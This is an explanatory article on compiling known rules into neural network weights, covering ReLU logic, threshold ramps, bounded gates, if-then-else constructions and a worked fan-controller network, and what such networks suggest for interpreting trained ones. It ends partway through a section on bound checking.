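# Compiling symbolic rules into neural network weights, and what this shows about interpreting trained networks

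## What it means to compile a rule into weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights nearly always come from training, in which a computer starts with random values and changes them little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Compiling a rule into weights means starting from a known rule, working out weights that carry it out, and setting them directly, much as a compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor. The result is called a compiled network.

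Compiled networks are mostly small, and there is little point in using them just to run a rule, since a few lines of ordinary code do that faster. They are interesting because we know exactly what they compute and how. Interpretability research tries to work this out for large trained networks, where it is unknown.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Neural networks are built from units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The most important function here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a function like this, no number of units could express an "if", because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

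A layer is a group of units that process the same inputs in parallel. In a feedforward network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, with no loops, and the last layer produces the network's output.

Suppose a bus company allows its buses to be two minutes early or late, and wants to know by how many minutes a bus misses that allowance. The inputs are the actual arrival time a and the scheduled time s, both in minutes past the hour. One layer of two units is enough, with an output that adds them up:

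late = ReLU(a − s − 2)

early = ReLU(s − a − 2)

output = late + early

The "late" unit has weight 1 on a, weight −1 on s and a bias of −2. The "early" unit has the two weights the other way round and the same bias. For buses due at 20 minutes past:

| Arrival a | Schedule s | late | early | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 21 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the "early" sum is 20 − 26 − 2 = −8, which ReLU turns into zero. The weights come from the rule by a line of algebra, without any training, and the same algebra shows that the network is right for every pair of times within the hour, including those not in the table.

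### Setting weights and finding them

Training would produce such a network from examples with known answers instead of from a rule. It also needs a measure of error, usually something like the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each weight and bias would raise or lower the error, and moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it.

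Suppose every number in the bus network is already right except the bias of the "late" unit, which is −1 and should be −2. For the bus that arrives at 26, the output is 5, the right answer is 4, and the squared error is 1. Raising the bias by a tiny amount raises the error by twice that amount, so the slope is 2. With a step size of 0.1, one training step lowers the bias by 0.2, to −1.2, and the output falls to 4.8. After a few dozen steps, the bias is very close to −2. Real training adjusts all the weights at once, over thousands or billions of examples.

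Gradient descent uses only the error in the output, with no reference to lateness, so any weights that make the error small will do, and there are always many. For example, multiplying the weights and bias of the "late" unit by ten and the weight from that unit to the output by a tenth leaves the network's function unchanged. The examples may also leave part of the rule open. If every bus in the training data were late, a network whose "early" unit always stayed at zero would fit the data perfectly, but its output would wrongly indicate no problem for a bus fifteen minutes early.

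The weights of compiled and trained networks also tend to look different. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) examines a written network, meaning a compiled network whose weights a language model chose without any training. GPT-6 Astra wrote this one for the arcade game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero, and those were large, with a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. A network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward) used nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08 and none reaching 9.

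### What interpretability looks for

The weights of a trained network are a long list of unlabelled numbers like 0.08. Mechanistic interpretability tries to turn that list into an algorithm that a person can follow, which is roughly how *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it. The practical motive is assurance about how AI systems will behave. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review that Apollo Research put together, names that as a goal and says the methods still need conceptual and practical improvement.

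A handful of ideas do most of the work, and the bus network can illustrate nearly all of them.

A representation is the way a network's internal values encode a variable. Here the encoding is simple because the value of one unit is the minutes of excess lateness. Trained networks often use more complicated encodings. A variable may correspond to a direction in the space of internal values, which is a particular weighted combination of many units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines the feature, the field's basic object, as such a direction.

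Researchers often look for representations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a variable from a network's internal values. A probe trained on the values of the two units for a few hundred buses will learn to tell whether a bus is more than two minutes late, because that is true exactly when the "late" unit is above zero. But a probe's success shows only that the information is present. If the network had a third unit that copied the bus's route number but had a weight of zero in the output, a probe could recover the route number perfectly even though the network never uses it. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats probes as useful clues, not explanations, and calls for causal tests as well.

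An interchange intervention is one such test. Suppose we run the network on the bus that arrives at 21, for which the "late" unit and the output are both 0. Halfway through, we replace the unit's 0 with 4, its value for the bus that arrives at 26, and let the calculation finish without changing anything else. If the unit represents excess lateness and the output adds it on, the output should change from 0 to 4, and it does. The same swap on the route-number unit changes nothing. An explanation that correctly predicts the results of such swaps over many pairs of inputs is likely to be faithful, meaning that it matches what happens inside the network as well as a few of its outputs.

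A circuit is the subset of a network's parts that produces a given behaviour. The circuit for early buses consists of the two inputs, the "early" unit, and the output. Deleting the "late" unit would not change the output for any early bus. Finding circuits in a network with billions of weights is much harder, and one suspected reason is superposition.

Superposition means storing more variables than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. The bus network doesn't need it, but a network that stores three yes-or-no variables in two numbers does. Such a network can assign each variable an arrow in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). It stores the sum of the arrows for the variables that are on. To read a variable, it multiplies the stored pair by that variable's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products. If only the first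 variable is on, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. If the first and second are both on, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of those two variables reads half as strongly as it would alone. The scheme therefore works well for variables that are rarely on at the same time. It also makes the network harder to interpret, because the first stored number depends on all three variables and the second depends on two.

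### Networks built from rules since 1943

Some of the earliest artificial neural networks were compiled ones. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled nerve cells that either fire or stay silent. A cell fires when enough of its excitatory inputs fire and none of its inhibitory inputs does. They proved that a logical expression can describe the behaviour of any net of such cells without loops. They also proved the converse, which matters more here: for any logical expression of a certain kind there is a net that behaves as it describes. The expression has to come out false when all its inputs are false, because a cell that receives nothing never fires. (The bias of a modern unit removes this restriction.)

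The proof is also a procedure for "constructing nervous nets to order", and McCulloch and Pitts applied it to an illusion. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it is held there longer. Their rule for heat is that the sensation occurs if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and did not fire two steps ago. The sensation of cold requires the cold receptor to have fired at both of the last two steps. They built a net from these two rules, starting with the innermost part of each expression and working outwards. They also observed that indefinitely many differently wired nets can always implement the same expression.

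Researchers later turned to training, a change that *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes as trading the readability of those hand-set connections for performance. Some researchers wanted both. Towell and Shavlik's *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) presented KBANN, which translates a set of logical rules into a network and then trains it. A rule such as "A if B, C and D hold and E does not" becomes a unit with weights 4, 4, 4 and −4 and a threshold of 10. The weighted sum of its inputs is 12 when the condition holds and at most 8 otherwise. KBANN's units use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU, so the unit's value is about 0.88 when the condition holds and at most 0.12 when it does not.

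Towell and Shavlik credited this translation to McCulloch and Pitts and to the logician Stephen Kleene, and claimed only the training afterwards as their own. One of their rule sets shows why the training was needed. It came from the biological literature and described promoters, the stretches of DNA that precede genes, but it recognised none of the 53 promoters in a set of 106 sequences. In almost every comparison, KBANN's trained networks did better on unseen DNA sequences than methods that learn from examples alone.

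Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, compiled rules that require memory. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. A recurrent network, which feeds its values back in at the next step, can learn to imitate an automaton from examples. But its internal encoding of the states may drift, so that it handles short strings correctly and fails on long ones. Omlin and Giles instead set the weights directly, using one unit per state plus one to signal acceptance or rejection, with every non-zero weight equal to a chosen strength H or to −H. They tested a network built from a 100-state automaton on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. It performed poorly when H was small and made no errors when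 H was above 6.3. They also proved that for any such automaton, some finite H keeps the network correct on strings of any length. Testing only on short strings could easily have missed the difference between the built network and a trained one.

Researchers then turned to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss et al., 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts, and *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that a general-purpose language model could write the weights of small game-playing networks itself, without a compiler.

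Older work gives constructions, with proofs, for writing logic and automata into weights. For rules that operate on ordinary numbers, and for whole programs, much depends on details such as how large a weight has to be and over what range of inputs the construction stays exact.

It is less clear what can be learned from a compiled network about one that learned the same behaviour from data. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, argued that in most cases of practical importance some symbolic system matches a given neural network arbitrarily closely, but may be no easier to interpret than the network. The existence of matching rules is therefore weak evidence that a trained network can be interpreted. A compiled network may also bear little resemblance to a trained one. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, had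 language models write networks for 20 unpublished games, and judged that the results were programs in network form, unlike the networks that training produces. If that is right, a compiled network can suggest what to look for in a trained one, but evidence that it is there has to come from the trained network's own weights and internal values.

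## Writing conditions and gates with ReLU units

The rule "if the bus is more than five minutes late and there was no accident on the route, refund the fare, otherwise refund nothing" contains a comparison, some logic and a choice between two numbers. ReLU units can do all three, but the logic is exact only when its inputs are flags, which are exactly 1 when a condition holds and exactly 0 when it doesn't. The comparison is exact only outside a narrow band around the threshold, and the choice is exact only for numbers up to a bound.

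### Logic on flags

Let a and b be flags. NOT a is 1 − a, and it takes no unit at all: a unit that needs "not a" puts a weight of −1 on a and adds 1 to its bias. AND takes one unit:

a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The sum a + b counts how many of the two conditions hold. Subtracting 1 leaves 1 if both do and 0 or −1 if not, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. OR follows from NOT and AND, because "a or b" is false only when both are false. Writing 1 − a and 1 − b into the AND unit and negating the result gives

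a OR b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

XOR, the exclusive or, is true when exactly one of the two holds:

a XOR b = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

Its first term is the count, and its second term takes 2 away when the count reaches 2.

| a | b | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

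XOR is the only one of these that needs two units. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, calls it the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron (a network with one layer of weights) cannot compute, and says that this observation helped cause the slump in neural network research from about 1969 to 1986. Whatever the weights, a unit's sum for (0, 0) plus its sum for (1, 1) equals its sum for (1, 0) plus its sum for (0, 1). So the two inputs where XOR is true can't both have larger sums than the two where it is false, or both have smaller ones, and a function that only rises or only falls with the sum can't separate the two pairs. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same course, solves XOR with a hidden layer and hand-designed weights. It adds that people in 1969 could write such weights for a known function but had no broadly effective way to train them.

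ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) also computes XOR, with different weights. It is the bus network of late and early units without the two-minute allowance.

The AND unit extends to any number of conditions. Suppose a rule has k required conditions and m forbidden ones. One unit is enough, with weight 1 on each required flag, −1 on each forbidden flag and a bias of −(k − 1):

ReLU(required flags − forbidden flags − (k − 1))

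If all k required conditions hold and no forbidden one does, the sum is k − (k − 1) = 1. Any violation lowers the sum by at least 1, so the unit outputs 0. For Towell and Shavlik's rule "A if B, C and D hold and E does not", the unit is ReLU(B + C + D − E − 2). It outputs exactly 1 or 0, while their sigmoid unit only came close to those values.

The ReLU unit reliably computes AND only if each input is exactly 1 or 0. If ten required flags are all 0.95, the unit outputs 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 instead of 1, because the errors add up and the unit doesn't round them off.

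These pieces already give an if-then-else for true-or-false values. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (2023) writes "if c then p else q" as "(p and c) or (q and not c)". With ReLU units this becomes

ReLU(p + c − 1) + ReLU(q − c)

A plain sum can replace the OR because at most one of the two terms can be 1. Choosing between two arbitrary numbers is harder, and so is computing the flag c from a number.

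### Thresholds are ramps

A flag for "more than five minutes late" ought to jump from 0 to 1 as the lateness x passes 5. No ReLU network can do this. Weighted sums and ReLU are continuous, which means that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output, and feeding continuous functions into one another always gives a continuous function. The nearest available thing is a ramp, which rises from 0 to 1 over a short distance d above the threshold t:

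ramp(x) = [ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(x − t − d)] / d

When x is at most t, both units output zero. Between t and t + d, only the first is active, and the ramp is (x − t)/d. Above t + d, both are active and x cancels out, leaving d/d = 1.

A smaller d brings the ramp closer to a jump, but dividing by d means giving the units an output weight of 1/d:

| Width d | Output weight | Flag at x = 5.05, for t = 5 |
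|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |

This is one way a compiled network can end up with weights in the hundreds. A steep ramp also magnifies errors. With d = 0.001, an error of 0.0005 in x can change the flag by 0.5 if x is close to the threshold.

With d = 1, the ramp is exact for whole-number thresholds and inputs. If t = 5, it is 0 at 5 and 1 at 6, and there are no integers in between. If the company records lateness in tenths of a minute, d = 0.1 is exact in the same way. *Primitive Recursion without Composition* (2026) uses this to turn programs on integers into recurrent ReLU networks. Its basic piece is the ramp ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1), which is 0 for every integer u ≤ 0 and 1 for every integer u ≥ 1. The network matches the program at every step of a computation that starts from a proper integer input, but the two are not the same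 function on all real numbers.

When the inputs are continuous, the designer can only choose where the ramp goes. A ramp from 5 to 6 never flags a refund for a bus less than five minutes late, but it only partly flags some that are later. A ramp from 4 to 5 fully flags every bus at least five minutes late, but it also partly flags some that are less late. *Chronological stability for nonstationary matrix refinement* (2026) centres the ramp on the threshold, so its selector is exact except in a narrow band on either side.

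Depth can replace large weights. Ten layers that each double their input multiply it by 1,024 with no weight above 2, so a ramp of width 1 applied to the result is only about 0.001 wide in terms of the original input. *Statistical Gains from Looped Estimation under Parameter Budgets* (Tian and Shen, 2026) uses repeated doubling to sort an input into one of many narrow cells. No weight in that part of the network exceeds 22, however narrow the cells are, but narrower cells require more passes through the repeated layer.

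Two ramps side by side test for equality. For integers I and j,

ReLU(I − j + 1) − 2 ReLU(I − j) + ReLU(I − j − 1)

is 1 if I = j and 0 otherwise. It is the flag for "at least j" minus the flag for "at least j + 1". With j = 4, the three terms give 0 at I = 3, then 1 at I = 4, then 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 at I = 5, and 4 − 6 + 2 = 0 at I = 7. XOR is the same test applied to the count a + b with j = 1. The third term is missing there only because a count of two flags never gets past 2.

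### The exact gate

Refunding the fare x if the flag e is 1, and nothing if it is 0, amounts to multiplying e by x. A unit can't do that directly, since it multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and never by each other. But e takes only two values, so the network needs just two cases of multiplication: passing x on and blocking it. A gate does this with two units and a bound C, a number at least as large as |x| can ever be:

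e·x = ReLU(x − C(1 − e)) − ReLU(−x − C(1 − e))

Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove this in a few lines in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*. If e = 1, both C terms vanish, leaving ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This equals x because the first unit outputs x when x is positive, and the second outputs −x, which is then subtracted, when x is negative. If e = 0, the inputs to the two units are x − C and −x − C. Neither is positive as long as |x| ≤ C, so both units output 0.

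In terms of weights, the first unit has 1 on x, C on e and a bias of −C. The second differs only in having −1 on x. With C = 10:

| x | e | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 7 | 0 | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(−17) = 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | ReLU(4) = 4 | ReLU(−24) = 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | ReLU(3) = 3 | ReLU(−13) = 0 | 3 |

The gate fails in the last two rows. When x is 14, it exceeds the bound by 4, and the gate outputs that 4 although it should be closed. When x is 8 and the flag is 0.5, the gate outputs 3 rather than 4, because it subtracts C(1 − e), here 5, instead of scaling x. The subtraction stops at zero, so with the same flag, an x of 4 would give an output of 0.

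Making C very large prevents leaks but also makes the gate more sensitive to errors in the flag. A flag of 0.99 instead of 1 takes 0.1 off the value when C = 10, but 10 off when C = 1,000, so an 8 comes out as 0. A good bound is therefore one the designer can prove and that isn't much larger than necessary.

Anand and colleagues work out a value of C for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the total future reward expected from each action in each state. Rewards have a maximum size R, and each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount γ below 1, so no table entry can exceed R + γR + γ²R + ... = R/(1 − γ). The gates also have to pass the changes to the entries, which can be up to twice as large, so C = 2R/(1 − γ) is enough. With rewards up to 1 and a discount of 0.9, C is 20.

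The gate is simpler if x is never negative, because the second unit is then always at zero and can be removed. If x is itself a flag, C can be 1, and the gate becomes ReLU(x + e − 1), the same as the AND unit. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) uses a related construction with a flag m that is −1 or 1 and values between 0 and a bound. ReLU(m) and ReLU(−m) turn such a flag into two 0-or-1 flags, one for "on" and one for "off".

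A gate can also block the output of a whole network. In *Learning Piecewise-Smooth Dynamical Systems*, Murari, Budd and colleagues (2026) run a ReLU network on inputs from a bounded region, so its output is also bounded, and carry a flag alongside it unchanged. A final gate, which uses the bound on the output, passes the output if the flag is 1 and blocks it if the flag is 0. Unlike a branch in ordinary code, this saves no computation, because the network runs in full before the gate discards its output.

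### If-then-else and table lookup

Two gates, one on e and one on 1 − e, give "if e then p else q" for arbitrary numbers. There is a better version with a single gate on the difference:

if e then p else q = q + gate(e, p − q)

If e is 1, the gate adds p − q and the result is p. If e is 0, it adds nothing and the result is q. With p = 12, q = 5 and C = 10, the results are 5 + 7 = 12 and 5 + 0 = 5. Here C only has to bound the difference between p and q. Either a connection that skips the layer of gate units or two extra units in that layer can carry q forward, since ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q) = q. Once the flag has been computed, this construction with q fixed at 20 is enough to implement a rule like "if the alarm is on and it is hot, pass this value, otherwise output 20".

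The two versions behave differently when the flag is a fraction. Suppose both branches are 8, so the output should be 8 whichever is chosen, and let e be 0.5 and C be 10. Two separate gates each output 3, for a total of 6. The single gate receives a difference of 0, so its two units have the same sum, the gate outputs 0, and the result is 8. A gate whose value is zero outputs zero for any flag between 0 and 1. *Chronological stability for nonstationary matrix refinement* uses this property. Its selector is a fraction only near certain seams, where the state it selects is already zero, so the gate's output is exact everywhere.

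Another option is to let the network multiply values directly. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) presents Cajal, a language for programming a conditional directly into a network and leaving the rest to training. *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) compiles its conditionals into what it calls soft branching, where the network evaluates both branches and returns the weighted mixture e·p + (1 − e)·q. For a flag e of 0.5 and branch values p = 8 and q = 0, this gives 4 instead of the ReLU gate's 3. Soft branching also suits training better. When a ReLU gate is closed and x is well within the bound, a small change in e doesn't change the output, so the gradient doesn't indicate whether opening the gate would help. With soft branching, the derivative of the output with respect to e is p − q, which is zero only if the branches agree.

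Table lookup is an if-then-else with many branches. Suppose flags e₁, ..., eₙ mark which row to read, with exactly one of them on. The sum of the gated values e₁x₁ + ... + eₙxₙ is the value in that row, and computing it takes 2n units. For the values 7, −3 and 4 and the flags 0, 1 and 0, the gates output 0, −3 and 0, which sum to −3. Anand and colleagues read the Q-table this way. They also use gates to write to it. The network computes one change and sends it to a gate for every row, and only the gate for the current state's row passes it on.

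If the designer knows the entries beforehand, lookup needs no gates. The entries can be the output weights of the equality tests. To store 30, 10 and 50 under the integers 1, 2 and 3, the network computes

30·[I = 1] + 10·[I = 2] + 50·[I = 3]

where each bracket stands for the three-unit test above. For I = 2, the result is 10. For I = 2.5, which the table doesn't contain, two of the tests are at 0.5 and the result is 30, halfway between the neighbouring entries. This could mislead someone who saw only the output, since 30 is also a valid entry.

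Tian and Shen use gates to run a program in stages. Their network applies the same layer repeatedly, and that layer contains the instructions for every stage. Each stage has a flag that is on only while that stage runs, and each instruction has a gate that blocks it outside its own stage. The last instruction of a stage turns on the next stage's flag. In one part of the network, the flags are 0 or a large common scale instead of 0 or 1. The bounds grow with that scale, so by the same argument as before, the inactive instructions contribute exactly zero.

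### Conditionals whose branches meet

A conditional doesn't always need a flag. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, starts from the fact that ReLU is already one: "if x ≥ 0 then x else 0". The maximum of two numbers is nearly the same statement, "if x ≥ y then x else y". Subtracting y from both branches turns it into "if x − y ≥ 0 then x − y else 0", which is ReLU(x − y), and adding y back gives

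max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

The maximum of x and y is ReLU(x − y) + y. For 8 and 3 this is 5 + 3 = 8, and for 3 and 8 it is 0 + 8 = 8. The minimum is y − ReLU(y − x). Both formulas are exact for all real numbers and need no ramp or bound. Huybrechs combines them into a network that sorts a list exactly. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) compiles nested min and max expressions of one variable into networks two units wide, with at most one layer for each level of nesting.

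The maximum is so easy because its branches agree at the point where the condition switches: if x = y, it doesn't matter which of them the statement returns. This is the general restriction. A ReLU network can carry out

if a(x) ≥ 0 then b(x) else c(x)

for all real x in a range only if b(x) = c(x) wherever a(x) = 0 and the condition switches. Otherwise, the output would have to jump. A refund of 2 for every minute beyond five passes this test, and 2 ReLU(x − 5) computes it exactly. A flat refund of 10 for any bus more than five minutes late fails it. For the same reason, it makes no difference in a compilable rule whether the condition is "above" or "at least".

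Huybrechs gives a formula for the case where a(x) changes sign once, at a point x\*, and is positive to the right of it. Let v be the value that the branches share at x\*, and write B = b − v and K = c − v for how far each branch has moved away from it. The network has to add B on the right, K on the left, and neither on the wrong side. ReLU(B) won't generally do that, because B may be positive on both sides. The solution is to compare B with a multiple of a that is large enough to outgrow it:

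output = v + β ReLU(a) − ReLU(βa − B) + ReLU(K − γa) − γ ReLU(−a)

The designer picks positive constants β and γ so that βa − B and γa − K, like a itself, are negative to the left of x\* and positive to the right. On the right, the last two terms are zero, and the two before them give βa − (βa − B) = B. On the left, the β terms are zero, and the others give (K − γa) + γa = K.

As a test, take a(x) = x, b(x) = 2x and c(x) = −x. The branches meet at 0, so v = 0. With β = 3 and γ = 1, βa − B = 3x − 2x = x and γa − K = x + x = 2x. Both have the right signs.

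| x | 3 ReLU(x) | −ReLU(x) | ReLU(−2x) | −ReLU(−x) | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −5 | 5 | −(−5) = 5 |

With β = 1, which is too small, the output at x = 4 would be 4 instead of 8. The flag-and-gate method can also give a wrong output. With a ramp from 0 to 1 and C = 10, its flag at x = 0.5 is 0.5, so the gate blocks the difference of 1.5 between the branches, and the output is −0.5 instead of 1.

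The constants play the same role as C in the gate. C has to exceed the size of a value, and β is large enough if it exceeds the size of B relative to a. Huybrechs says that suitable constants exist if the functions are Lipschitz on a bounded interval, meaning that their steepness has a limit, but the condition also has to move away from zero fast enough. If a(x) = x³ and b(x) = |x|, with v = 0, β would have to be at least 100 at x = 0.1 and at least 10,000 at x = 0.01, so no constant works near the switch. In his examples, a(x) is x minus a constant, so the problem doesn't arise.

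Those examples compute curves such as x² by folding. To square a number between 0 and 1, the network uses an if-statement to fold the interval at ½, which takes 0.8 to 0.2. Since 0.8² = 0.2² + (2 × 0.8 − 1), the network only has to square 0.2 and add a correction of 0.6. It then uses the same if-statement to fold at ¼ and at ⅛. The fold at ¼ leaves 0.2 unchanged, and the fold at ⅛ takes it to 0.05, with a correction of 0.0375. If the network stops there and treats 0.05² as zero, it gets 0.6375, against a true value of 0.64. Each fold about doubles the number of straight pieces in the output and cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

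In the squaring network, the correction is "if x is above the fold then a straight line, else 0". The line is zero at the fold, so the statement is continuous for any input, which Huybrechs calls structural continuity. Using the same trick for eˣ requires a different statement. After the fold at ½, earlier layers supply two numbers, z₁ and z₂, which are e raised to the folded x and to minus the folded x. The statement is then "if x > ½ then e·z₂ else z₁". For arbitrary z₁ and z₂, it can jump at ½. With z₁ = z₂ = 1, for instance, it jumps from 1 to 2.718. But with the values the earlier layers supply, both branches equal 1.649 at the fold. This continuity is analytical, meaning that it depends on a property of exponentials that the designer knows but the program's text doesn't show.

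Huybrechs' formula can handle this case with β = 2.139 and γ = 1.649. For x = 0.8, the condition a = x − ½ is 0.3, and the output is 1.649 + 0.642 − 0.065 = 2.226, which is e to the power 0.8. For x = 0.2, the output is 1.649 + 0.067 − 0.495 = 1.221, which is e to the power 0.2. In the full network, z₁ and z₂ are themselves approximations from deeper folds. The network matches the program only when x, z₁ and z₂ are consistent with one another. Given z₁ = z₂ = 1 at the fold, it outputs 1.649, which matches neither branch. This never happens if the earlier layers work properly, but someone testing the layer alone on arbitrary inputs would conclude that it is wrong.

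Network size, like continuity, limits what can be compiled. A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers and units, so a loop can run only as many times as the designer allowed for, and no variable can grow in size while the program runs. Huybrechs considers it evident that most algorithms cannot be compiled into such a network.

### Units that can jump

ReLU networks can represent only continuous rules, but a different unit removes this restriction. Murari and colleagues work with physical systems that change abruptly, such as a block whose friction reverses as soon as it starts to slide the other way. Their unit outputs x + J if x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, which is ReLU with a jump of size J at zero. With J = 1, subtracting an ordinary ReLU leaves an exact step from 0 to 1. At x = 3 the difference is 4 − 3 = 1, and at x = −3 it is 0 − 0 = 0.

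The flat refund can then be represented exactly. The formula 10 × step(x − 5) gives the refund from five minutes on, and 10 × (1 − step(5 − x)) gives it only above five minutes, so the network can distinguish "at least" from "above". To test whether a point lies in a region with m straight sides, the network computes one step for each side, adds the results and applies another step at m − ½. Gates on these flags can then select a different linear formula in each region. Murari and colleagues show that such a network can represent any rule of this kind exactly on a bounded set of inputs, including any jumps at the borders.

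Steps are hard to train because they are flat on both sides of the threshold. Moving the threshold slightly almost never changes the output, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow. Murari and colleagues avoid this by locating the jumps before training, from sudden changes of velocity in the data, and then keeping them fixed. After the steps produce the flags, every part of the network that receives x itself uses ordinary ReLU units, so training cannot introduce a jump anywhere else.

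## Assembling rules into one network and checking it

A fan in a server room normally runs at speed 20. If an alarm is on and the room is hot, it should follow a demand signal instead. The inputs are the alarm a, which is 0 or 1, the temperature x, a whole number of degrees from 0 to 100, and the demand y, which can be anything from 0 to 100. The rule is:

if a = 1 and x > 30 then y else 20

The rule needs a ramp, an AND and gates. What remains is to fit them together and make sure that the result is right.

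### The fan controller

Three layers of units are enough, with an output that adds up the last layer:

Layer 1: r₁ = ReLU(x − 30), r₂ = ReLU(x − 31), a, y

Layer 2: e = ReLU(a + r₁ − r₂ − 1), y

Layer 3: p = ReLU(y + 100e − 100), q = ReLU(20 − 100e)

Output: p + q

The difference r₁ − r₂ is a ramp that is 0 up to 30 degrees and 1 from 31 degrees. The unit e computes the AND of this ramp and the alarm. The last two units, p and q, are gates with a bound C of 100. The gate p passes y when e is 1, and q passes 20 when e is 0. Each gate needs only one unit because the value it passes is never negative. The first two layers also contain copies of a and y, which ReLU leaves unchanged because they are never negative either.

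In the table below, the rows of each layer form its weight matrix.

| Layer and its inputs | Unit | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from (a, x, y) | r₁ | 0, 1, 0 | −30 |
| | r₂ | 0, 1, 0 | −31 |
| | a | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| | y | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2, from (r₁, r₂, a, y) | e | 1, −1, 1, 0 | −1 |
| | y | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3, from (e, y) | p | 100, 1 | −100 |
| | q | −100, 0 | 20 |
| Output, from (p, q) | | 1, 1 | 0 |

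That makes 35 weights and biases, of which 18 are not zero. Here are some inputs run through the network:

| a | x | y | r₁ | r₂ | e | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 70 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 1 | 31 | 70 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 45 | 70 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

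### The general procedure

The same steps work for any rule built from these operations. The designer orders the operations and puts each one in the layer after its last input becomes available, so the longest chain of operations sets the depth. Additions and subtractions don't need layers of their own. For example, r₁ − r₂ is part of the weights of e. According to Huybrechs, the passes of a loop can all go side by side in one layer if they don't depend on one another, but each pass needs a new layer if it uses the result of the one before.

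The next step is to carry values forward. A layer receives only the outputs of the layer before it, so every value needed later has to be copied through each layer in between. This takes one unit per layer if the value is never negative and two if it can be. Three of the fan controller's eight units only copy values. In bigger networks, copying can take up most of the width. Huybrechs' folding networks have to keep the input of every fold until the matching unfolding step. With 25 folds, this takes about 50 units per layer. His network for the powers of x up to the tenth, which has 25 folds, is 68 units wide and 52 layers deep.

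Next, the designer works out a bound on how large each value can get, layer by layer, starting from the ranges of the inputs. In the fan controller, y never exceeds 100, so C = 100 is enough for the first gate. The second gate handles only the constant 20, so C = 20 would have been enough there.

Software can do this step by interval bound propagation, one of the methods that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) examine in *No Soundness in the Real World*. It calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value from the bounds on its inputs. In exact arithmetic, these bounds are safe but can be very loose. In the fan controller, r₁ and r₂ both come from the same x, so their difference never exceeds 1, and p never exceeds 100. But the method uses only their separate ranges, 0 to 70 for r₁ and 0 to 69 for r₂. It therefore gives e a range from 0 to 70, as if r₁ could be 70 while r₂ is 0, which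 would allow p to reach 7,000. More advanced methods track such relations, but the designer of a compiled network often knows them already.

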